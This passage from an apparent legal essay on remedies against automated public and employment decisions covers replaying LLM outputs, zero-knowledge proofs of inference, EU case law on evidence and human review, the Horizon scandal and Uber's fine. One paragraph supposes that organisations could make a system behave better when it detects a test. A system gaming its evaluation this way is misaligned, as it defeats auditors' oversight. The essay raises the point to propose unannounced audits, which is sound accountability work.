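The fix from Thinking Machines Lab makes the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With it, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 42 seconds with the fix and 26 without it.

Engineers have since reduced the slowdown from making outputs repeatable. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34% for its open-source server software, and added a seed for each request so that outputs repeat even above temperature zero. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) points out that one request needing repeatable output used to slow down all the others. In a test with eleven requests, one such request cut the server's total speed by 56%. The LLM-42 system generates text the fast way, then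 checks it in blocks of fixed size and redoes whatever does not match. This reduced total speed by about 3%, because the system checked only the request that needed repeatable output. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a very large model built with order-independent software from the start and reports minimal overhead.

Cost is therefore no longer a strong objection for an office that runs its own model, but the office has to turn on the repeatable mode for the original decision. If it uses the mode only for the replay, every replay will give the same answer, but that may not be the answer the claimant got.

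An office that rents a hosted model has less control than it had two years ago. OpenAI introduced a seed setting in 2023 but warned that "determinism is not guaranteed". Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026, and Google deprecated its own in July. Customers also cannot choose which other requests are processed in the same batch as theirs. Deployers currently cannot promise exact replay for these models.

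### Agents and a world that has changed

A decision is also harder to rerun if the agent searched databases or used other programs, because those sources change. Suppose an agent looked up the claimant's employer on 4 May and found two entries. After the clean-up on 2 June, the same search finds one. The claimant would be paid in the replay, and a hurried reviewer might conclude that the agent had misread the file.

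The office can avoid this by giving the agent the recorded results instead of letting it search again. That works as long as the agent makes the same requests. If one early token differs, or if the reviewer corrects the income, the agent may request a bank statement it didn't request the first time, and the record will contain no result for that request.

A frozen snapshot of the sources would make it possible to answer such new questions. Many databases can keep old versions of each row, so that a search returns what it would have returned at 02:14 on 4 May. This is practical for the office's own data but seldom possible for a tax authority's live register or for the open web, where the office has only the pages it saved. The replay also has to be isolated from live systems, or the agent may stop the payments again.

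### A range of outcomes instead of one answer

If exact replay is impossible, the office can run the case many times and count how often each outcome occurs. For example, if a language model had decided on the suspension, the office could run it 50 times with the recorded income and 50 times with the correct one.

| Income in the input | Suspensions in 50 runs | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
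| €1,800, as recorded | 45 | 90% | 79% to 96% |
| €900, as corrected | 3 | 6% | 2% to 16% |

Out of every 100 runs with the false income, about 90 end in a suspension. At most 6 of those would have ended the same way with the correct income, so the error made the difference in at least 84 of 90, or 93%. Nobody can be certain what would have happened on 4 May, but few reviewers would need stronger evidence. With a case file of 40,000 tokens, the input for 100 runs costs about $16 at the $4 per million tokens that Releasebot lists for Gemini 4 Carbon.

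A handful of runs is too few to estimate how often a model makes a given decision. If a model suspends in 47% of runs, about one in twenty sets of four runs will all be suspensions. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) retested 65 requests that a model had approved in one, two or three of four runs. After 34 more runs of each, only 24 requests still had an approval rate between 25% and 75%.

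The count can also reveal a problem that correcting the data would not fix. If the model suspends in 27 of 50 runs when every input is accurate, chance has in effect decided the claimant's case. Irrelevant details can also change the outcome. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), GPT-4o-mini made different decisions about money in 3.8% of comparisons between two versions of the same complaint written in different styles.

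*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic output altogether and for examining the whole distribution of outputs. For remedies, this is partly right. A model that always gives the same answer can hide how close the case was, and a claimant who narrowly lost would lose every rerun. But the office can make the original decision repeatable and still, if someone complains, vary the seed to see how often the result holds.

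Someone in the office who can choose the seed could rerun a close case until the model suspends, and then log only that run. The office can prevent this by fixing the seed before the model runs, for instance by calculating it from the decision identifier and a secret number whose fingerprint an outside body already holds.

### Proving which model produced the output

Replaying a decision requires access to the model, which a provider may refuse to give the claimant or even the office. The provider can instead publish a cryptographic commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. It can then produce a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model turned a given input into a given output. An outsider can check this proof without running the model or learning anything else about the weights.

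Kroll and colleagues use the same tools in their proposal for proving that an authority applied one rule to everybody. In a definition reproduced on P2P Foundation's *Accountable Algorithms* page, Ed Felten, who worked on that proposal, calls a public algorithm accountable if a sceptical member of the public can verify afterwards that a particular output was correct.

Such a proof is easy to produce for a fraud score with four factors, but much harder for a language model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an existing system, zkLLM, on Llama 2, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters. One proof took 388 seconds to produce and 2.4 seconds to check. At that rate, proofs for a million decisions a year would take about twelve years of machine time. Proofs for 5,000 contested decisions would take about 22 days, which an office could manage.

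A lighter method from the same researchers takes about 6 milliseconds to commit to the computation and 12 milliseconds to check. It opens the values along a path through the network instead of proving every step, so it gives a weaker guarantee, and it reveals the weights on that path. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately, so that several machines can share the work. Its proofs take about 6.9 KB per layer for layers up to 768 numbers wide, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model from 2019. Today's leading models are far larger, and nobody has shown that a provider could routinely and affordably prove their decisions.

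These proofs also usually work with whole numbers, so the office would have to make the original decision in the same whole-number form, or the proof might concern a slightly different calculation. Even a perfect proof would not reveal the duplicate employer record, and neither would a replay. For most disputes, it would be simpler for the provider to deposit a copy of the model with an independent auditor who can run it under a duty of confidentiality.

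### Whether the right requires replay

No court has held that an effective remedy includes rerunning the decision, and the case against such a duty is strong. Nobody can reproduce a caseworker's reasoning, and the law has never required it. States also have discretion over how they provide relief. If a tribunal sets the score aside, decides the claim promptly from payslips and orders the office to pay the arrears, the claimant loses little by not learning whether the model would have produced 0.71 again.

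Deciding a benefit claim afresh works because entitlement depends on facts that still exist and the office can pay later what it should have paid in May. Where either condition fails, a fresh decision is a weaker remedy. If the claimant was evicted in June, paying the arrears will not get the flat back, and a claim for compensation may depend on whether the false record caused the suspension. A fresh decision helps a rejected job applicant even less, because the employer has filled the post and nobody can tell from a second look at one application whether the software marked it down because of the applicant's origin. To find that out, someone has to run the old model on the application with only the origin changed.

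The EU duty to explain the principles "actually applied" is also a reason to keep the original model. An office with an opaque model can prepare and store the explanation when it makes the decision. If it waits until somebody asks, it needs the original model and cannot use the vendor's replacement.

The right is therefore better read as allowing a deployer to go without replay only if it has another way to establish whatever the person needs to prove. A benefit office that uses a simple score has no good reason to go without replay, because rerunning the score is easy. An employer that screens applicants through a hosted model has a harder choice. It can use a model whose weights it can keep, or it can test each contested rejection before the vendor withdraws the hosted model, which may give it only two months.

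## Access to the evidence and the burden of proof

The welfare office holds the record of the suspension and the model that produced it, so it can check the score of 0.71 at any time. The claimant has only a decision letter and a payslip. The law can narrow that gap by giving the claimant access to what the office holds, or by making the office prove that its decision was right. European law does both to some extent, but leaves many cases uncovered.

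### Secret evidence and its limits

The principle of equality of arms underlies both approaches. In *Dombo Beheer v. the Netherlands* (1993), a company and its bank disputed what they had agreed at a meeting attended only by one representative of each. The Dutch courts heard the bank's manager as a witness but refused to hear the company's representative, because they identified him with the company. The European Court of Human Rights held that this put the company at a substantial disadvantage. By analogy, an office should not be able to rely on a rerun of its fraud model at a hearing if the claimant cannot test it, though no court has held this.

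In EU law, a court infringes the right to an effective remedy if it bases its decision on facts and documents that a party had no chance to examine, as the blog post *Case C-300/11 ZZ v Secretary of State* (2013) notes. The main exception is state security. ZZ, a French and Algerian national, had lived in the UK with his family for about fifteen years when the government refused to let him back in on security grounds. A special commission heard part of his appeal without him or his lawyers. A special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer, represented his interests but could not freely discuss the secret material with him after reading it. The commission dismissed the appeal and put most of its reasons in a closed judgment.

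The CJEU ruled in June 2013 that a state may withhold the grounds of such a decision only as far as strictly necessary. The national court must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, and the state must prove that disclosure would compromise its security, as the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Case Watch* explains. The state must always tell the person the essence of the grounds. When the case returned to London, the Court of Appeal distinguished the grounds from the evidence, according to WLR Daily's *ZZ (France) v Secretary of State for the Home Department (No 2)* (2014). The need for confidentiality can affect how the state discloses the essence of the grounds, but cannot justify withholding it.

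*ZZ* concerned the free movement of EU citizens. Reneman's *Expulsion of EU Citizens on the Basis of Secret Information* argues that it matters in other fields of EU law too, and in *GM* (2022) the CJEU applied similar reasoning to a refugee whose protection Hungary had withdrawn. If the rule were applied to the fraud score, the office could keep its sources secret but would have to disclose the income mismatch, the same result as under *Csüllög*.

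As the special advocate's position also shows, letting a representative see evidence withheld from the client is a weak safeguard, because the representative cannot check that evidence with the client. A lawyer who has studied the fraud model but cannot mention the employer entries to the claimant will never find out that the claimant has only one job.

### What a person can get from the logs

J.M. worked for a Finnish bank and was also its customer. In 2014 he learned that colleagues had opened his customer file several times. In 2018, after the bank had dismissed him, he asked who had opened it, when and why. The bank explained that somebody with his surname owed money to a customer he advised. Its auditors had wanted to know whether that person was J.M., which could have meant a conflict of interest. The bank refused to name the employees who had opened the file.

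In *Pankki S* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union treated each opening of J.M.'s file as processing of J.M.'s personal data. A person can therefore demand the date and purpose of each consultation under the GDPR. The dates help the person check whether the processing was lawful at the time. The log also shows how often staff looked at the file, which the person can compare with the purpose the bank gives. The organisation may have to provide a copy of the log entries if the person needs them to exercise their rights.

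Names are different because they are also the employees' personal data. The bank has to disclose them only if the information is "essential" for the person to exercise their rights, and only after weighing the employees' interests, as Courthouse News reported. The Court's reasoning concerned employees acting under the employer's authority and instructions, but the Finnish nurse in *I v. Finland* suspected colleagues of reading her file without any authority, so she would probably have had a stronger claim to names than J.M. did.

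Suppose an AI system scores a claimant's file at 02:14, the claim is suspended at 06:00, and the suspension letter states that a caseworker reviewed the file. By inference, the claimant can ask when staff opened the file and for what purpose. If nobody opened it between the scoring and the suspension, the claimant can show that the statement is false without learning any staff names.

The other consequence concerns figures that software calculates. The Court repeated its earlier ruling that a copy must reproduce the data faithfully, and that a person may need the context to understand data generated from other data. The recorded income of €1,800 is such a figure, so the office should probably supply the two employer entries it was calculated from. But the right of access covers only the claimant's own data, not other claimants' outcomes, which a person who suspects discrimination would need.

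### Discrimination cases that shift the burden

The person who makes a claim usually has to prove it. An agency can make the burden on an individual much heavier by demanding money and leaving the recipient to disprove the debt, as happened under Australia's Robodebt scheme. Discrimination law has done the most to ease the claimant's burden of proof, but its leading cases all predate automated decisions.

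In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish employer paid individual supplements for qualities such as flexibility and training, but employees could not tell how it had calculated their pay. Their union compared the wages of 157 workers and found that the men earned 6.85% more on average. The CJEU held that if a pay system totally lacks transparency, and a woman shows that women earn less than men on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. It reasoned that women would otherwise have no effective way to enforce equal pay.

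An employer that sets pay with an opaque model would be in much the same position as Danfoss. By inference, it could not rebut the presumption of discrimination by saying that the model decided. It would have to show what the model rewarded and why, which would be far easier if it had kept decision records. But *Danfoss* also requires a pay gap, so a model's opacity alone does not shift the burden of proof.

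Galina Meister, who held a Russian engineering degree, had no figures to support her discrimination claim. A German company looking for a software developer had rejected her two applications without saying whether it had hired anyone. In *Meister* (2012), the CJEU held that EU law gave her no right to that information, but that a national court could treat the company's refusal to disclose any information as one factor in deciding whether to presume discrimination. The national court could also consider that the company did not dispute her qualifications and had never interviewed her. The German Federal Labour Court nevertheless dismissed her claim in 2013.

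*Meister* would suggest that a rejected applicant today ask the employer in writing for the score, the criteria and the hiring outcome. A complete refusal could count against the employer, again by inference, but the applicant would still need other evidence. An employer might keep its response from counting against it by supplying some uninformative data.

In *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007), statistics were enough to shift the burden of proof to the government. Czech authorities had placed eighteen Roma children from Ostrava in special schools for pupils with learning difficulties, largely on the basis of psychological tests. According to the applicants' figures, 50.3% of Roma pupils in the city attended such schools, compared with 1.8% of other pupils. The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found these figures sufficient to presume indirect discrimination,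 meaning a neutral rule that disadvantages a group. The government then had to justify the difference and could not. The Court saw a danger that the tests were biased, and it did not need to examine each child's placement.

A standardised test that sorts children is similar to a scoring model that sorts job applicants. Suppose a screening tool invites 120 of 400 applicants under 40 (30%) and 12 of 100 applicants over 50 (12%). If age made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand rounds. The older applicants may have been less qualified, but a court that followed *D.H.* would require the employer to show this. To shift the burden, the applicants would first need the counts, which only the employer has and which they cannot demand under *Meister*. An equality body with the power to obtain the counts could solve this problem.

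These rules also give little help to the claimant with the duplicate employer record, who alleges an error rather than discrimination. *I v. Finland* is the better authority for that claim because the European Court of Human Rights refused to let the public body benefit from its own missing records.

### Liability for defective software

The EU has extended the shift to injuries from faulty products, including software. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the revised Product Liability Directive, covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules.

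Under Article 9, a claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court must then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets during and after the case, for instance by restricting who reads them. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, which would help a claimant who would otherwise receive a large volume of logs.

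Article 10 leaves the claimant to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but lets the defendant rebut a set of presumptions in the claimant's favour:

- **The product was defective** if the defendant does not disclose the evidence, if the product breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- **The defect caused the damage** if the claimant has established the defect and the damage is typical of it.
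- **Either or both** if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, and the claimant shows that the defect or the causal link is likely.

The wording "at the defendant's disposal" may leave a gap. A manufacturer that never logged a decision has nothing to disclose, so a court may be unable to presume a defect from its failure to produce evidence. The directive's recitals partly close this gap by treating a product's lack of legally required logging as a breach of safety rules. The AI Act's postponed logging duties therefore matter to injured people as well as to regulators.

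The CJEU had already moved in this direction under the old rules. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), it held that pacemakers from a group with a significantly raised failure rate could count as defective without proof that the particular device was faulty, as Mondaq's *Defective by design* recounts. A court might apply similar reasoning to every decision made by a model version with a known bug, provided the directive covers the harm.

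Article 6 does not cover the harm caused by most of the decisions in question. It limits compensation to death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Lost benefits, a refused loan, discrimination and a breach of privacy do not qualify in themselves. A claimant whose suspension led to diagnosed depression might have a claim if the software was defective, but could not recover the missed payments alone. National law may provide other routes.

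The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have filled some of these gaps by setting rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in fault-based claims, meaning claims that somebody acted wrongly. A court could have ordered disclosure about a high-risk system and, under certain conditions, presumed that the defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission gave discrimination by recruitment software as an example. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and LexisNexis' *EU product liability for AI and software* (2025) examined the effects the following month. People with purely financial losses therefore still depend on national fault rules, which differ between countries.

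### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

In criminal cases, by contrast, English courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Post Office Horizon scandal showed how hard that evidence can be to get.

Horizon was accounting software that Fujitsu supplied for Post Office branches. When it showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch, responsible for the money. *Establishing innocence when computer data indicates guilt* (Elkington, 2024) reports that courts convicted more than 900 people of theft and false accounting on the basis of Horizon data between 1999 and 2015.

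Many subpostmasters suspected the software but could see only their own branch's figures. Fujitsu held the detailed audit data and a log of known errors, and the Post Office often prosecuted without obtaining the audit data. Seema Misra's lawyers repeatedly asked for more disclosure before her trial in 2010 and received only part of what they requested. The jury convicted her, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. Lee Castleton represented himself in a civil case over a shortfall of about £25,000, lost in 2007, and had to pay the Post Office's costs of about £321,000, which bankrupted him.

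In 2019, in a case brought by more than 500 claimants, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, could cause shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it found that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating each shortfall as a real loss that the accused had to explain. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in May 2024.

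Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer document to show that the computer had been "operating properly", or that any fault had not affected the document. Parliament repealed the section on the Law Commission's advice. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that the common-law presumption that a computer was working properly took its place. If the defence can show that the software may have malfunctioned, the prosecution must prove that it worked.

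It is less clear how much the presumption itself contributed to the convictions. A writer who followed the cases closely knows of no subpostmaster's case in which anyone quoted it (Post Office Scandal, *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*). Section 69 was also easy to satisfy. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords let a store detective with no expertise in computers confirm that the tills had worked. A Fujitsu employee could presumably have done the same for Horizon. The missing logs look like the more serious problem, since neither rule would have given Misra's lawyers the error log.

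#### Reform so far

The Ministry of Justice called for evidence on the presumption in early 2025. It proposed to cover software-generated evidence, including AI output, but not text messages, photographs or breathalyser readings. In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti moved an amendment to bring back section 69, then withdrew it (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

By the next debate, on 10 March, a peer who had met the minister expected a change to the Criminal Procedure Rules instead of legislation. He regretted that this would leave the presumption in place, and also asked for changes to the civil rules, which matter to people in Castleton's position. Baroness Kidron asked how a person could argue their case "without having proper access to the system from which the evidence emerged", according to Parallel Parliament.

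Procedural rules can probably solve only part of the problem. In June, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee (2026) agreed that it could not use its rules to determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. The same limit would presumably prevent the committee from abolishing the presumption. It could still require prosecutors to hand over error logs early, which might help defendants more.

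*Computer-Generated Evidence*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, raises the fair objection that simply reversing the presumption would waste scarce court resources, because somebody would have to prove the accuracy of every computer record. One compromise would be to let a party rely on the presumption only after disclosing the known faults and the relevant logs. This would take little work for a routine bank statement and would have changed the Horizon cases considerably.

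AI also makes "working correctly" harder to define. A fraud model that is right about nine people in ten may be working as its developers intended even when it is wrong about the tenth. Similarly, the score of 0.71 was calculated correctly from a false record. A court that presumed only that the software had run properly would have no reason to accept the income figure, but it could easily confuse software that runs properly with data that is accurate.

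### Scores that teachers could not check

The school district in Houston, Texas, scored teachers with a statistical model that estimated how much each had improved pupils' test results. It used the scores in deciding whom to dismiss. The software company SAS calculated the scores and kept its method secret from the teachers and the district. The district did not audit the scores and conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own scores.

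The union sued, and in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) a federal court allowed its claim that the procedure was unfair to go to trial. The judge noted that a teacher could lose their job because of an error in the data or the code that nobody discovered. Correcting a mistake was difficult because the district would have had to rerun the analysis for everybody, which was expensive and could change other teachers' scores.

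The court did not order SAS to reveal its method. It observed that the district could respect the trade secret and still comply with the constitution by not dismissing people based on secret scores. The case settled before trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify. The ruling therefore established only that the teachers' claim under American constitutional law could go to trial. That law binds public employers but not private ones.

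The teachers' expert saw far more of the computer code than any teacher could, but still failed to reproduce the scores. This suggests that an expert needs a working copy of the system and the exact data, which a preserved model and a decision record provide.

### A right to test the system

Stewart's March 2026 proposal would give a person who receives an adverse decision "evidentiary rights" to check the inputs, test alternatives and compare similar cases before suing. The person would have 30 days to ask for a test interface, where they could submit up to 50 altered versions of their data to the model version that made the decision. If the organisation had not kept that version, the presumption would favour the person.

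If changing an input changes the outcome, the person would have grounds for an appeal, and the organisation would have to justify the difference. Stewart imagines Maria, a 58-year-old engineer whom a hiring tool rejects with a score of 0.42, below the cut-off of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to explain why the year matters, although the higher score doesn't prove age discrimination.

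The statistical case for the proposal is weak. Stewart collected 168 legal disputes about algorithms. Among those that had ended, people with some access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109, and people without it in 1 of 11. But one researcher coded every case, and the same paper elsewhere gives the number without access as 13. Lawyers also avoid cases they cannot prove, and Stewart accepts that the gap almost certainly reflects this selection. Some of the coding also looks doubtful. The paper lists *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) as a case that failed on legal immunity after full scrutiny of the algorithm, but the US Supreme Court decided it on other grounds, before any exchange of evidence.

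The fairness argument doesn't depend on these numbers. People should be able to contest a decision on the strength of the evidence, but at present their ability to do so often depends on whether they can afford to obtain it. However, the three rights carry quite different risks.

| Right | Main risk | Protective design | Difficulty today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the inputs | Identifying an informant or another person in the file | Redact the source but disclose the fact | Routine if the office stores inputs and sources |
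| Testing alternatives | Copying the model or learning how to avoid detection | Limit the queries, return only the outcome, or let an expert run the tests | Routine for a simple score, costly for a large model, sometimes impossible for a withdrawn one |
| Comparing similar cases | Revealing other people's data | Publish group figures, or let a court expert read individual files | Costly, and often impossible if nobody recorded the trait in question |

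Trade secrets are a weak reason to refuse a check of the inputs, since the data are part of the claimant's own file. If a company claims a trade secret, the dispute must already go to a regulator or court under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

#### How much fifty queries reveal

Stewart estimates that 50 queries explore less than 1% of the possible combinations in a typical system, too few to copy it. That is reassuring for a complicated model, but 50 queries can be enough to copy a simple one. The fraud score adds a fixed amount for each of three factors, so four queries reveal the whole formula. The interface returns 0.20 with none of the factors present, 0.50 with only the mismatch, 0.35 with only the move, and 0.26 with only the late form. In general, a score that adds up *n* separate yes-or-no factors needs *n* + 1 queries, so 50 are enough for 49 factors.

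Returning only "suspended" or "paid" would hide the numbers, but a claimant who tried every combination would still learn that payments stop only when the mismatch and the move coincide. A fraudster could then avoid suspension by not reporting a move. The office could prevent most of this abuse by letting claimants test only corrections that they can support with a document. The claimant with the payslip would then need one query, with an income of €900, and would learn almost nothing about how to cheat. A person who suspects discrimination needs more freedom to test changes, because nobody can document a different ethnic origin.

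The limit can also be too low for a language model whose answers vary, because comparing 50 runs on the original data with 50 on the corrected data takes 100 queries for a single question. It would be better to limit the number of questions and let the office repeat each one as often as necessary.

Organisations might also cheat by making the system behave better when it detects a test. Stewart suggests unannounced audits with unusual queries, and penalties for treating tests differently. A regulator could also submit test cases through the ordinary application channel, where nothing obvious marks them as tests.

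#### Other people's files

Group figures protect privacy only if the office controls which figures people can combine. Suppose 20 claimants in a village have an average fraud score of 0.50, and the 19 who did not move house recently have an average of 0.49. Anyone with both figures can calculate the remaining person's score as 20 × 0.50 − 19 × 0.49 = 0.69. A minimum group size of ten would not prevent this, because both groups have more than ten people. The office therefore has to check each new request against the figures it has already released, or publish a fixed set of tables.

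For the duplicate employer record, the office might only need to disclose that its import of 16 April had created duplicate entries for 212 people. The claimant's account would then be very hard to dispute, and no one else's details would leave the office.

Where individual files matter, a court-appointed expert can read them and report only the conclusion. Stewart proposes something similar for fraud detection, with licensed representatives who test the system for the affected person. They would need to be free to discuss the claimant's own data with the claimant, or they would face the same problem as special advocates. Their fees are another obstacle, since an expert could easily cost more than a month of suspended benefit. Stewart therefore suggests publicly funded testing services. An appeals body could reduce the cost further by examining one faulty import on behalf of everyone it affected.

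## Human review that can change the outcome

A payslip and the two employer entries prove that the claimant's recorded income is wrong, but the payments resume only when someone with power over the case accepts the proof. Laws and company policies often promise a "human in the loop", which can mean either a caseworker who looks at the score of 0.71 before the payments stop or a reviewer who examines the suspension afresh after the claimant complains.

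### Before the decision and after a complaint

Checking each suspension in advance can spare people the loss of a month's income, which no appeal fully makes up for. But the caseworker doing the check has no complaint to examine. The claimant hasn't heard of the suspension yet, so they haven't sent the payslip or explained that they have only one job. The caseworker sees only the office's file, which lists their income as €1,800.

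The right to an effective remedy mainly concerns the person or body that reviews a decision after it is made. The tests of independence, binding powers and fair procedure in *Khan*, *Silver* and *Chahal* all apply to a body that receives a complaint. By inference, though no court has put it this way, an office could satisfy Article 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights with a fully automated first decision if it had a good reviewer, while a careful caseworker would not be enough without one.

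France's data protection act lets public authorities make some individual decisions by algorithm alone, under certain conditions, but forbids them to decide administrative appeals that way. The Constitutional Council relied partly on that safeguard when it upheld the rules in 2018.

The EU's AI Act deals mostly with the earlier stage. Article 14, which will apply to benefit scoring from December 2027, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard or override its output, but it doesn't give the claimant a right to reach them.

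### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as *SCHUFA*, treats this as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody objects. There are three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
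- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The CJEU requires the same minimum in any law that authorises automated decisions. A welfare office that automatically suspends payments at a threshold of 0.65 therefore needs a law that allows this and gives the claimant access to a human.

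The GDPR provides for human intervention "on the part of the controller", meaning the organisation responsible for the data. An employee of the welfare office would meet this requirement, even one who works beside the fraud team. Where Article 13 of the Convention also applies, such a reviewer may not be independent enough, so a procedure can comply with the GDPR without being an effective remedy.

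If a caseworker seriously considers each file before the payments stop, the decision is no longer solely automated, so neither Article 22's prohibition nor the GDPR's right to human intervention afterwards applies. A benefit claimant can normally still use an administrative appeal, but a rejected job applicant may have no review procedure and have to sue.

In a survey by the Dutch data protection authority, nearly two in five residents didn't know the right exists, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

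### Scores that someone else relies on

In *SCHUFA*, a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

If the CJEU had accepted that answer, OQ could have been left without an explanation from anyone. The agency would not have had to explain the lender's decision, and the lender generally could not explain how the agency had calculated the score. The Court instead held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

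As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, this conclusion depended on the German court's factual finding that banks refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The judgment doesn't settle whether the same would hold if banks refused in 80% of cases. By analogy, if caseworkers confirm nearly every suspension that the fraud model proposes, the score may legally count as the decision even though an official signs the letter.

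### The proposed amendment

The European Commission plans to turn the prohibition in Article 22 into a conditional permission. As PPC Land notes, this would let a company make a decision by automated means alone even where a human could have made it.

In April 2026, the presidency of the Council, which represents the member states, proposed a compromise that would keep the prohibition and the three exceptions, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). But a recital would make the contract exception easier to use, because an automated decision could count as "necessary" for a contract even if the decision could be made another way.

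The Council has since agreed its position, but negotiations must wait for Parliament, so the current Article 22 still applies. Both the Commission's text and the April compromise would allow more companies to make decisions without a human. The reviewer who handles a complaint would then often be the only person to look at the case.

### Uber's drivers

Uber deactivated the accounts of several drivers for alleged fraud and said that employees in its risk team had reviewed the cases. A lower court accepted this, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did not, because Uber had not shown that the employees' involvement was much more than a symbolic act. Among other things, Uber had not explained what qualifications or knowledge the employees had. A company that relies on human involvement therefore has to be able to prove that the involvement was more than symbolic.

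The Dutch data protection authority went much further in August 2026, when it fined Uber €824,990,000. The case began with 171 French drivers, whose complaint the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, took to the French regulator in 2020. It passed to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the board of European data protection authorities, the conduct took place between 2018 and 2022. The authority found that:

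- Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers when it suspected fraud or when customers rated them too low
- it permanently deactivated drivers whose ratings stayed low
- Uber had not told drivers enough about these automated decisions

The French regulator CNIL refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in *Automated decisions* (2026). In *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling reported for Reuters that the suspected frauds included unnecessary detours and trips that drivers accepted without meaning to complete.

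Uber disputes some of the facts, saying it never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. Sterling also reports Uber's argument that the fine is disproportionate because the company deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That number excludes temporary suspensions and other years. In ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), the company calls the policies historic and says it now offers human reviews and appeals. The EDPB confirms that the violations have stopped. Uber has appealed, and no court has issued a final ruling.

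Human review on appeal would not by itself resolve the regulator's objection. Later review makes an automated decision lawful only if one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies, and the authority's deputy chair said that a human should have looked at these decisions first. The fine is therefore useful guidance on human involvement before a decision, but much less useful on how good a reviewer has to be.

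### The Platform Work Directive

Under Article 10 of the EU's directive on platform work, a human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, with no exception for contracts or consent. The people who oversee the automated systems must have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so.

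Article 11 requires the platform to give written reasons for a suspension no later than the day it takes effect, and to provide a contact person with whom the worker can discuss the facts. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must send a precise and substantiated written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks.

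The platform's time to reply runs from the worker's request, but its time to correct a mistake runs from the original decision. A driver who asks for a review on day 10 might therefore get an answer on day 24, ten days after the platform should have corrected the mistake. Article 11 also excludes people who count as "business users" under an older EU regulation on online platforms, which may leave out some self-employed workers.

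Member states had to turn the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Only four met the deadline (Stawiska 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, EUobserver). They were Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania (Haász 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli 2026). Those in the other 23 countries generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company until their national parliament acts.

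### Whether people catch the errors

A reviewer who simply agrees with the software is of little use, whatever their legal powers. Psychologists call the tendency to trust automated output too readily "automation bias", and experiments have produced different estimates of how strong it is.

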